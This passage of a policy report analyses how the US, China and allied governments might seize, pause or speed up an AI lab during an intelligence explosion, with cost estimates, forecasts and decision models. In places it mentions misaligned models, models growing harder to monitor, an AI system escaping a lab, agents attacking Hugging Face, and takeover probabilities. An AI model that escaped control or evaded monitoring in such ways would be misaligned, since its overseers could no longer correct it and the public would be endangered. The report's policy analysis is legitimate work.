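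At the closing price, the two counts give values of $1.58 trillion and $2.16 trillion. Even the lower one is more than a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. A buyer would also take on the company's commitments to pay for computing power, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) describes such deals as non-cancelable. The share price already reflects these commitments, so they would not raise the compensation, but taxpayers would have to pay them later if the lab stopped earning money.

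A temporary seizure should cost much less, because the government pays to use the lab rather than to buy it. The price depends on how compensation is calculated. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so a rent based on past earnings, as with the railways, might come to about $1.3 billion for 60 days. If a court instead awarded an 8 percent annual return on $1.58 trillion, 60 days would cost about $21 billion.

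The owners could also claim compensation for lasting damage to the business. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that its owners could seek payment for the customers they had lost. A lab could lose customers and researchers within weeks of a takeover.

Some supporters of nationalization don't want to pay the lab's owners at all. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) suggests giving them "$20 and bus fare". The suggestion is a provocation, and the Takings Clause would not allow it.

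### The price before or after the breakthrough

The date used to price the shares affects the government's bill even when there is no secret. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 in late November. By December 3 the price was 62 percent higher, which adds about $600 billion to the bill, using the lower share count.

News of an intelligence explosion could move the price much further. If it tripled the company's value, the government would owe $1.58 trillion at the price before the news and $4.7 trillion at the price after it. The price could also collapse if investors expected a pause or a disaster.

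The owners would argue for the later price because their company did the research and an informed buyer would know about it. They could add that a government shouldn't profit by seizing a lab before the public learns of its research. The government would answer that courts exclude value created by the government's own needs. In 1949 the Supreme Court refused to compensate a tugboat's owner for the value added by the government's wartime demand for tugs. Officials could also argue that an informed buyer would pay little for a model that nobody may legally run.

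The owners probably have the better legal argument about the breakthrough itself, because the government didn't create it. The best policy is less obvious. If the government pays only the earlier price, a lab has a strong reason to hide its progress, and the government may depend on that lab to report an intelligence explosion. If it pays the full later price, it rewards labs for racing to the most dangerous point and may be unable to afford the seizure.

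As a compromise, the government could pay the owners the average share price from the weeks before officials heard the news, plus part of any later profits if independent experts found that the new system could be used safely. A misaligned model would then earn them nothing extra, which seems fair. Courts might still award more. The Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days, which would stop insiders from profiting on the exchange, although investors would learn from the suspension that something had happened.

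### What eleven forecasters expected

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the workshop that produced the most careful estimate of how likely any of this is. The organizers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, whose experience included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and AI companies.

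The organizers asked participants to assume that someone in the United States had built the first AIR-10 system by the end of 2035, and to estimate how likely it was that the government had led the project. An AIR-10 system makes a lab's algorithmic research ten times faster. The government counted as leading the project only if it decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model.

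The workshop lasted three hours and followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Participants first made estimates alone and wrote down their reasons. They then saw each other's answers under pseudonyms, looked at data on 35 past American innovations, discussed their disagreements and made final estimates, which the organizers averaged. The protocol doesn't push people toward a consensus.

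On average, the participants' median estimate was 34 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28. They divided the 34 percent among five kinds of project:

| Kind of project | Estimate | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | 14% | The government would not have to pick one winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
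| One private contractor | 9% | Labs want to build the system anyway and would gain funding | The government may not want to pick a winner, and Congress is slow to fund one |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private research and hire the staff | Government labs are far behind in talent and chips |
| Nationalization midway | 4% | A disaster could call for fast, decisive action | The public and lobbyists would object, and employees might resign |
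| Legal compulsion | 3% | A military rival's advance could call for a quick response | It is politically unpopular, and labs are already trying to build the system |

Three participants thought competition with China made a government project more likely, and one pointed to the US government's long record of backing risky technology. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role. Four thought officials might move too slowly to organize a project before AIR-10 arrived, and one doubted that officials would find a research speed-up striking enough to act on.

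The historical data gave a higher figure of 59 percent when all five categories were weighted equally. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects but only 23 percent of past AI developments. Eight participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but first estimates still closely predicted final ones, so the discussion did little to resolve their disagreements. The participants also gave a 46 percent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project.

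Eleven people are a small sample, and there is little evidence on how well such methods work over ten years. The 4 percent for nationalization also covers only a takeover partway through building the first AIR-10 system. It does not include a seizure after officials discovered that a lab already had such a system. Two participants thought a government was more likely to nationalize a lab after seeing impressive results than during training, so the chance of nationalization in a crisis could be well above 4 percent.

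### What has changed since the workshop

The political objections look weaker now. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman privately pitched a government ownership stake to officials. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for public ownership of half of each large AI company. The Defense Department raised legal compulsion, the form that participants thought least likely, in its February ultimatum to Anthropic, but only over the terms for using a model.

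Other changes count against a government-led project. AI has sped up research sooner than many people expected, which leaves less time to organize one. Buying a single lab would now mean paying stock market investors more than $1 trillion. Overall, partial stakes and compelled contracts seem more likely than they did in 2025, and a planned purchase seems harder.

### Who should control the lab

Supporters of nationalization start by asking who has the right to make such large decisions. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a few owners can't be trusted with a technology this dangerous, and notes that the public can't see inside the labs. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, hope that public ownership would align AI models with democratic values instead of profit. They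 want the government to nationalize the companies if investors turn away, when buying them would be cheaper. In an intelligence explosion, the government might have to buy when investors were most eager and the price was higher.

Another argument for nationalizing the lab is safety. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* suggests that fewer independent projects would mean fewer chances for reckless or malicious use, and that governments are usually more patient than companies. It also warns that government control could concentrate power in dangerous hands and turn a race between companies into a more hostile one between states.

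Opponents doubt that officials would make better decisions. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that even partial public ownership would make officials choose which companies and technical approaches deserve support. It argues that this would reduce competition and innovation and threaten free speech, and it favors broad taxes or general regulation instead. The competition argument is strong against permanent ownership but weaker against a 60-day seizure that might prevent a catastrophe.

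Courts have already disagreed over whether the government punished Anthropic for its criticism. A president who commanded a lab could change how its model answered political questions without threatening anyone. Nationalization would bring democratic control only if Congress and the courts could begin supervising the president's use of the lab within days.

### Losing the people who know how it works

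Even a well-meaning government could damage what it seized. jhallard argues that a leading lab depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people never write down. Researchers often can't explain why one training run works and another disappoints. Seizing the weights, code and buildings would not give officials that knowledge. Meta hired top researchers from its competitors for enormous pay but, according to the essay, still failed to rejoin the leading labs.

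The essay describes a scenario in which the government forces a lab to retrain a model. The work takes twice as long as usual because people stop putting in extra effort. Three or four key employees leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who have strong convictions and enough money to quit. Their departures slow safety work across the company. Investors lose confidence, and the government guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

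Nationalizing the lab could drive researchers away and slow its work, which would be a failure for a government that wanted to keep the lab ahead. A government trying to slow an intelligence explosion might accept some loss of speed, but it would still need the alignment researchers, and other researchers who left might take their ideas to a competitor. A pause order would slow the research with less risk of driving people away. Seizure makes more sense if the lab's leaders have secretly broken such an order or are using the newest model to gain power for themselves.

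### Running the lab without its staff

The staff's bargaining power may not last. As AI takes over more of the research, jhallard expects power inside labs to move from researchers to executives, whom governments know how to pressure. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under coercion, while one with 15 executives overseeing automated research would be more like an ordinary defense contractor. The government might then get control by waiting, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that automating its own research is the core of its business plan.

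An intelligence explosion could quickly reduce the number of lab staff a government needs. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026, so a government that seized the lab then would still have needed most of the staff. At a multiplier of 50, it might need very few of them to keep the research going. The essay says that perhaps 50 people could remain irreplaceable, but that nobody knows.

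The researchers a government could replace with AI are also able to object to what it does with the lab. They can refuse to remove a safeguard, or resign and tell Congress why. The leak and the staff protests in AI 2027 both depend on people like them. If a few officials could run the lab with AI systems that obeyed them, they would not face this resistance.

A lab could therefore be easiest for a state to run when running it is most dangerous. A seizure law could reduce the danger by requiring the government to keep a minimum number of the lab's safety researchers and give them full access to the newest model and a protected way to report to Congress. The research might be able to continue without them, but keeping them would cost very little compared with the rest of the seizure.

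## What China and allied governments could do

The responses described so far are for a US government with authority over an American lab. The Chinese government might discover an intelligence explosion inside a Chinese lab, where it could give orders that an American president could not. Britain, France or Canada might learn of one inside an American lab and have almost no power over it.

### Beijing's levers

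The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the Chinese state has less reason to seize a private company because it can steer one without owning it. The article therefore describes the common assumption in Washington that China could nationalize a lab overnight as mostly misleading.

Some of that steering happens through the Communist Party. Chinese law requires companies to support party organizations among their staff, and the state sometimes takes a small stake that carries unusual rights. In 2021 a government-backed fund bought 1 percent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. There is little public evidence about what party committees inside AI labs do or whether their members would notice that research had sped up.

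Security law gives Chinese officials a more direct way to get information from a lab. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to hand over data that police and state security agencies need to protect national security. Officials could use these laws to demand training logs and chip records, and a lab could not count on a court to block the demands.

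Chinese regulators can also open a cybersecurity review. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, they began one and stopped the company from registering new users. Registrations did not resume until January 2023, 18 months later, which suggests that officials might struggle to keep a pause short.

China's strongest lever may be its control of computing sites. The Cairo Review describes state-owned companies building large computing platforms and a five-year plan that calls for national monitoring and dispatch of computing power. If a lab rents from one of these platforms, officials could cut off its access with a phone call. Most private data centers depend on the state-owned grid, so officials could cut their power. Chips that a Chinese lab rents abroad are harder to reach, but officials could still order the lab to stop using them.

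Beijing also restricts where researchers can go. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes private labs asking senior researchers to hand in their passports, sometimes as company policy and sometimes on government guidance. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) explains that rules in force since September 15 let officials formally ban citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules and may endanger national technological security. The ban has no fixed time limit, and officials can keep it secret from the person banned. In March 2026, the planning agency called two Singapore-based founders of the AI company Manus to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them about the company's sale to Meta and told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT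 Says* (2026).

### Internal use and the November plan

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Under these rules, a lab has to register a public chatbot but not a model that only does research for the lab.

A new law might close this gap. On November 3, 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, with transition periods to ease the burden on companies. A model's life cycle plausibly includes its training and internal use, but the announced principles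 do not specify whether it does.

They may also take a while to become law. China still has no single national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission had already promised on July 31 to speed one up, TMTPost reported in *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. In a crisis, Beijing could use its existing powers without waiting for a law. A law would help more by making labs report early. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes President Xi Jinping calling in July for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control.

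### Whether Beijing could act more easily

The Chinese government could probably order a pause faster than the US government, and would have much less reason to fear a lawsuit. Checking compliance would be no easier, because Chinese inspectors would have the same trouble distinguishing AI-run research from work done for customers, and local officials who had promoted the lab might play down the findings.

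China's leading labs also publish many of their model weights, and ifeng cites a study that found Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in worldwide downloads. If a lab published a model that could speed up AI research, Beijing could not recall the downloaded copies. Its first order should therefore forbid the lab to release anything, even before officials have checked the claim that an intelligence explosion is underway.

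Beijing might not want to pause. The Next Web cites a Stanford estimate that puts the best Chinese model only 2.7 percent behind the best American one. After years of trying to catch up, Chinese leaders could see an intelligence explosion as their chance to overtake the United States, and they might fear that Washington would exploit any delay. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, which might ease that fear.

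The Cairo Review argues that a clumsy nationalization could destroy what made the lab valuable, because China's AI progress depends on private companies, young researchers and the freedom to experiment. An exit ban can keep researchers in the country, but it can't make them work hard or share their best ideas. Even in the scenario AI 2027, where Beijing merges its best researchers into one national project, the process takes about a year.

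As in the United States, this argument for restraint would weaken once AI systems did most of the research. The Cairo Review predicts harsher measures if a lab becomes indispensable while resisting the state, if a major safety incident occurs, or if American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still relies on private firms. It also lists war or a crisis over Taiwan, and loss of control over computing power, as triggers. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and direct instructions. A cooperative lab would probably keep its owners but lose most of its independence.

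China's shortage of advanced chips makes a pause easier to enforce, because a lab with few chips has fewer places to hide a large training run. It also makes acceleration harder, because Beijing would have to take chips from other companies to give the leading lab more. Chinese labs use a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips, which need different software, so officials could not pool them in a week.

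### What an ally could find out

An ally would probably learn of an intelligence explosion in an American lab from its own intelligence services. If Washington did not already know, the ally could help most by telling it, since Washington has powers over the lab that no ally has. Britain and Canada could pass on the warning within a day through the Five Eyes alliance. France, which is not a member, would have to use its own contacts.

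If Washington already knew and had kept quiet, the ally would need information of its own. The European Union has the clearest right to ask for it. Its AI Act applies to companies based elsewhere that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A company that breaks the rules or refuses to provide information or access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

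The office has few people for this work. The Next Web reported that the responsible unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after the powers began, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Those requests were routine, and an urgent one could go out much sooner, but the European Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with a company.

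Before its powers took effect, the EU relied on labs to grant access voluntarily. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported. There is little public evidence that Britain or Canada has comparable powers, so both would probably still have to rely on a lab's cooperation.

An official request might also reveal that an ally had a source inside the lab. The Commission could reduce that risk by sending the same questions to every leading lab. It had reason to ask in November, when, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission can also interview employees during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

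### Whether EU rules cover an unreleased model

An intelligence explosion would probably involve a model the lab had never sold, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such a model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the arguments and treats the question as open.

The act covers people and companies that use an AI system in the EU, wherever its developer is based. An American lab might fall under the act if its staff in Paris used an internal coding agent, or if the agent ran in Texas and the lab sent the agent's research results to colleagues in Paris. Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive for general-purpose models. To do research, a model needs tools and permissions, and connecting it to them makes it part of an AI system. Once the lab puts that system into service, the law may count the model as being on the market.

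However, the act exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. A lab would argue that using AI to improve AI falls under these exemptions. The Commission could answer that a company building its next commercial product is not doing research for its own sake.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warned in September that companies could not assume their in-house models were exempt. She noted that an internal research model had played the broadest confirmed role when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a narrower duty to report serious incidents, one that begins only when a model reaches the market.

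Even if the Commission won this argument, a lab could undercut it by denying its European staff access to the model and its results. Ordering the lab to withdraw the model from the European market would also do little if the model had never been offered there. The US government could also block an inspection. If the Commerce Department sent the lab a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, showing the model to European evaluators could become an illegal export. If the lab had to choose, it would probably obey its own government and risk the European fine.

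### Offices, data centers and supply chains

An allied government has full authority within its own territory. Google DeepMind is the most important case because it has its headquarters in London, though its owner is American. British officials could question its managers and serve orders on its staff, which they could not do at a lab in San Francisco.

Britain could also act against a data center running the lab's research. Its Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, including ones to requisition property, if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations last at most 30 days and lapse after a week without Parliament's approval. Ministers would have to persuade Parliament, and possibly a court, that research inside a foreign company met that test. The lab could meanwhile move the work to the United States, and switching off the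 site might cut off British customers.

Supply-chain pressure would be too slow. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could hurt every leading lab by halting exports and repairs. But the lab would already have its chips, and making new ones takes about three months, so the crisis would probably be over before the lab ran short.

Washington could also retaliate quickly. In March 2025, Ontario put a 25 percent surcharge on electricity sold to three US states, then suspended it the next day after President Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminum. Sabotaging an ally's lab would be far more dangerous than any of these measures.

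### Joint diplomacy

Allies would have more influence together, but the institutions they want do not yet exist. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had discussed a safety organization with other governments. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on December 3 he was still calling for one to be set up very quickly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway have led a similar initiative, which 20 other countries signed and the EU supports. The United States has opposed international regulation. The EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the November midterms will make an agreement more likely, but Congress could not deliver one in a crisis lasting weeks.

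A narrow request would be more likely to succeed than a treaty. Allies could ask Washington to admit a few of their experts to the lab, share the assessment team's findings and consult them before ending a pause. In return, Britain could offer help from the experienced model testers at its AI Security Institute, since the US government has too few of its own. The allies should agree on the request before a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials in the exercises found negotiations too slow once a crisis had begun.

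### Protecting their own infrastructure

Defense at home is the only response an ally can begin the same day without anyone's permission. Officials could take the lab's AI agents off sensitive government networks, repair the most exposed systems and ensure hospitals, banks and power companies can run without outside AI services. The June order on Anthropic showed the risk of relying on those services, as foreign customers lost access to two models within hours. An ally should keep another model, even a weaker one, ready on its own chips.

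Allies could also prepare for an AI system that had escaped from the lab. A copy would need chips to run on, and some of those chips might be in their countries. Officials could ask cloud companies to report large new customers whose identities they can't verify, and agree with the companies on how to shut down a suspicious computing job. This would also protect the United States, because American officials could not search data centers in those countries themselves.

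The table compares the allies' position with those of the two governments that have their own labs. The entry for China's information is the hardest to judge because so little is public about what its officials see inside labs.

| | Washington, with a US lab | Beijing, with a Chinese lab | An ally, with a US lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Good for demanding records, doubtful for a pause, and dependent on a new law for a seizure | Very broad at home, but weaker over chips abroad and useless against published weights | Very little over the lab, full authority over its own territory and networks |
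| Information | The lab's records, government testers and whistleblowers | Can demand almost anything, though local officials may soften bad news | Intelligence, voluntary access, and EU requests that may not cover unreleased models |
| Speed | Hours to issue an order, which a court might then suspend | Hours or days to stop a lab, possibly much longer to let it restart | The same day for its own defenses, weeks for EU requests, months or more for a treaty or supply-chain pressure |

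## Choosing between acceleration and a pause when a rival may be close

If intelligence agencies thought a Chinese lab was only weeks behind, a US president might want to speed up the American lab instead of stopping it.

### What acceleration would involve

A government could help a lab most by giving it more computing power. New chips take about three months to make and power plants take years to build, so in the first weeks the extra chips would have to come from other companies. In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House draws up a plan in August 2027 to give trailing companies' data centers to OpenBrain if America's lead is threatened. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

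That would give OpenBrain 2.5 times as much computing power. Cotra's rule of thumb treats labor and computing power for experiments as equally important. Under that rule, research would go about 1.6 times faster if all the extra chips went to experiments, and 2.5 times faster if the lab also ran 2.5 times as many AI researchers. Moving the work could take weeks, and the other companies' customers would lose service.

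The government could also relax rules. Waiving permits for data centers and generators would help over a year or more, and IFP wants Congress to make sure companies can build data centers in America. Excusing the lab from safety tests and security rules would save time immediately, but it would remove the checks that matter most in an intelligence explosion. Sharing classified data with the lab could improve a model's work on weapons or code-breaking, but it would probably do little for AI research and would give a thief or a misaligned model more dangerous knowledge.

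Pooling chips can speed up the leading lab, but it can also let the lab switch to a safer, slower model without falling behind, as in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

### A simple decision model

Suppose the lab's newest model may be misaligned. Losses run from 0, for a good outcome, to 1, for a permanent catastrophe. The choice then depends on four numbers:

- *p*, the expected loss if the lab continues
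- *s*, the expected loss if the lab pauses and still finishes first
- *q*, the chance that the rival finishes first after a pause
- *r*, the expected loss if the rival finishes first

Continuing has an expected loss of *p*, and pausing has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*s* + *qr*. Pausing is therefore better when *r* is below (*p* − (1 − *q*)*s*) / *q*.

For example, if *p* = 0.20, *s* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.30, the threshold is (0.20 − 0.07) / 0.30, or about 0.43. The government should then pause unless it thinks a rival's victory would be at least 43 percent as bad as a permanent catastrophe.

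A rival's victory could be bad because its AI is misaligned, or because its AI is obedient and the rival uses it to dominate everyone else. If the rival's AI has the same 20 percent risk of catastrophe as the American lab's, *r* stays below 0.43 as long as domination would be less than about 29 percent as bad as catastrophe. Reasonable people will disagree about how bad domination would be compared with catastrophe, and technical evidence will not settle that disagreement.

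The model assumes that the intelligence explosion is real, that the government decides only once, and that the lab is certain to finish first if it continues. The last assumption biases the result against pausing. If the rival had a 10 percent chance of finishing first even without a pause, and a pause raised that chance to 30 percent, the threshold would rise to 0.55. But a pause may reduce the risk by less than in the example. If *s* were 0.15 instead of 0.10, the original threshold would fall to 0.32.

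Some experts would start from much higher risks. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, gives an example in which full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could lower that to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With those figures for *p* and *s*, slowing down is better as long as the rival's chance of victory is below 58 percent, even if that victory would be a total catastrophe. However, the 40 percent figure assumes regulation throughout the intelligence explosion, and a two-week pause would reduce the risk much less.

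### Changing the lead and the length of the pause

Suppose a pause as long as the lead gives the rival a 50 percent chance of finishing first, since the two sides would then be level. Suppose also that this chance rises in proportion to the length of the pause, and that every three months of pausing halves the risk from the lab's own model. Under these assumptions, a five-month lead and a three-month pause reproduce the original example. The table gives the value of *r* below which pausing is better.

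| Lead | Two-week pause | One-month pause | Three-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 5 months | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 10 months | Any value | 0.98 | 0.77 |

These thresholds show whether a pause is better than continuing, but not how long the pause should be. If *r* is 0.5 and the lead is ten months, a three-month pause has an expected loss of 0.16, compared with 0.19 for a two-week pause and 0.20 for no pause. With a five-month lead, the best pause lasts about a month and is barely better than continuing. With a two-month lead, even a two-week pause is too long.

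The weakest assumption is that three months would halve the risk. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that solving alignment would probably take more than a year. A short pause could still reduce the risk if it gave the lab time to discover that its newest model was misaligned and return to an earlier one.

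### How far behind China is

There is little public evidence on the size of the lead. The Stanford estimate that put the best Chinese model only 2.7 percent behind the best American one can't be converted directly into months. The following two figures are planning assumptions rather than measurements. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a US government determined to stay ahead of China could slow its labs by no more than a few months, which implies a lead of roughly that length. In one plan, Greenblatt (2025), of Redwood Research, assumes that the leading company is two to nine months ahead.

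Comparisons of public models may understate the American lead over China because American labs keep their strongest models internal. If an American lab's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, and a Chinese lab releases its models as soon as they are ready, a three-month gap between public models means a six-month lead. But Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, and nobody outside the labs can compare the unreleased models on each side.

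Public scores may also overstate the abilities of Chinese models that were trained on American models' answers. The Chinese labs that built them might fall further behind once the best American models were used only internally, unless they could steal one.

Chip supply matters more in an intelligence explosion than in a benchmark comparison. In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent's AI research multiplier in August 2027 is only 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain, and new American limits on chip exports are likely to widen the gap. A real Chinese lab with a model almost as good as an American one could fall behind in the same way if it lacked chips.

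A rival may close the gap sooner than the usual pace of research would suggest. If the remaining work would take ordinary researchers ten months, a rival whose AI speeds up research tenfold could finish it in one, if it had enough chips. Officials therefore need to know how fast the rival's research is going and how many chips it has, as well as how good its latest model is.

### When two countries can hold back

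The decision model assumes that the rival's actions don't depend on what the United States does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models both sides' choices. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work.

Two countries choose at the same time between a cautious pace and an accelerated one, and one of them reaches AGI first. The winner receives a benefit *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the cautious one wins with probability *x*, which is below one half.

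A country that accelerates alone raises its expected benefit by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each does best by holding back if the other does too.

For example, let *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, so that a country gains 20 by accelerating alone. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is below 20 and when it is above 20.

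| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

If the danger is valued at 10, a country gains by breaking an agreement to hold back. At 30, neither country would gain by breaking it, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. For an agreement to hold, Washington and Beijing would therefore each need to believe that the danger is large, know that the other believes it too, and be able to check what the other is doing.

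Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. A country can then punish a rival for accelerating by accelerating itself in every later round. The threat of punishment encourages caution most when AGI is far off and both countries earn more along the way by being cautious. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect 19 rounds of ordinary returns first. At 50 percent they can expect only one, so the threat is much weaker. Cooperation is therefore hard to start during an intelligence explosion, unless both sides already fear a catastrophe more than they want to win.

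Their model may understate the value of restraint by one country. It assumes that the full danger arises as soon as one country accelerates and doesn't grow if the second does too. Two hurried projects could easily be more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change the game they analyze. They also treat the countries as identical, but a country that is behind may value a tie much more than the leader does.

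Root (2026) is more pessimistic in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finding that mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but that each side's best strategy is to sabotage the other. Adding repeated rounds, powerful new weapons or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time. In both papers, cooperation therefore depends heavily on whether leaders believe that an uncontrolled AI could destroy their own country too.

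### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of sabotage could deter states from aggressive bids to dominate through AI. If one state made such a bid, its rivals would sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think AI powers are already in this position because large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

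Acceleration may be more dangerous than it seems. Giving one lab half the world's AI computing power would look very much like a bid for dominance, and China might attack before the lab could use it. A pause would give China less reason to attack. The United States could also threaten to sabotage any Chinese lab that tried to exploit the pause, which would make China less likely to try if Beijing believed the threat.

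There are several problems with relying on this kind of deterrence:

- **Detection.** A rival could learn of an intelligence explosion too late to act, since even the lab's own government may struggle to recognize one.
- **No clear line.** A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI research speeds up gradually. A nervous government might attack over ordinary progress.
- **Doubtful effect.** In AI 2027, the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent after it steals OpenBrain's model. They do no serious immediate damage, because China has moved much of its computing power to a hardened site with no outside connections. An attack also can't destroy ideas or hidden copies of a model.
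- **Escalation.** Bombing a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war.

Because of the danger of preventive war, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances between the two countries and greater resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience. They want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens, including attacks with AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the decision model, such preparation would lower *r* and make a pause easier to justify. But a government could do little of it in two weeks, so it would need to start before a crisis.

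### Five strategies for the years after

A pause or a burst of acceleration would last only weeks or months, so a government would need a plan for what follows. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) compares five strategies and recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The table uses estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, as summarized in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). The time runs from the first AI that fully automates coding to AI capable of taking over. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates.

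| Plan | What the United States does | Time | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | Agrees limits with China, and both open nearly all their AI research to inspection | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: US-led coalition | Sabotages China's AI program and spends the longer lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C: spending the lead | Lets the leading lab slow down while staying ahead | 1.1 years, or 1.5 with domestic regulation | 40%, or 45% with domestic regulation | 10–20%, or 8–25% with domestic regulation |
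| D: racing | Lets labs run at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S: global halt | Agrees with other countries to stop advancing the best models | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated separately |

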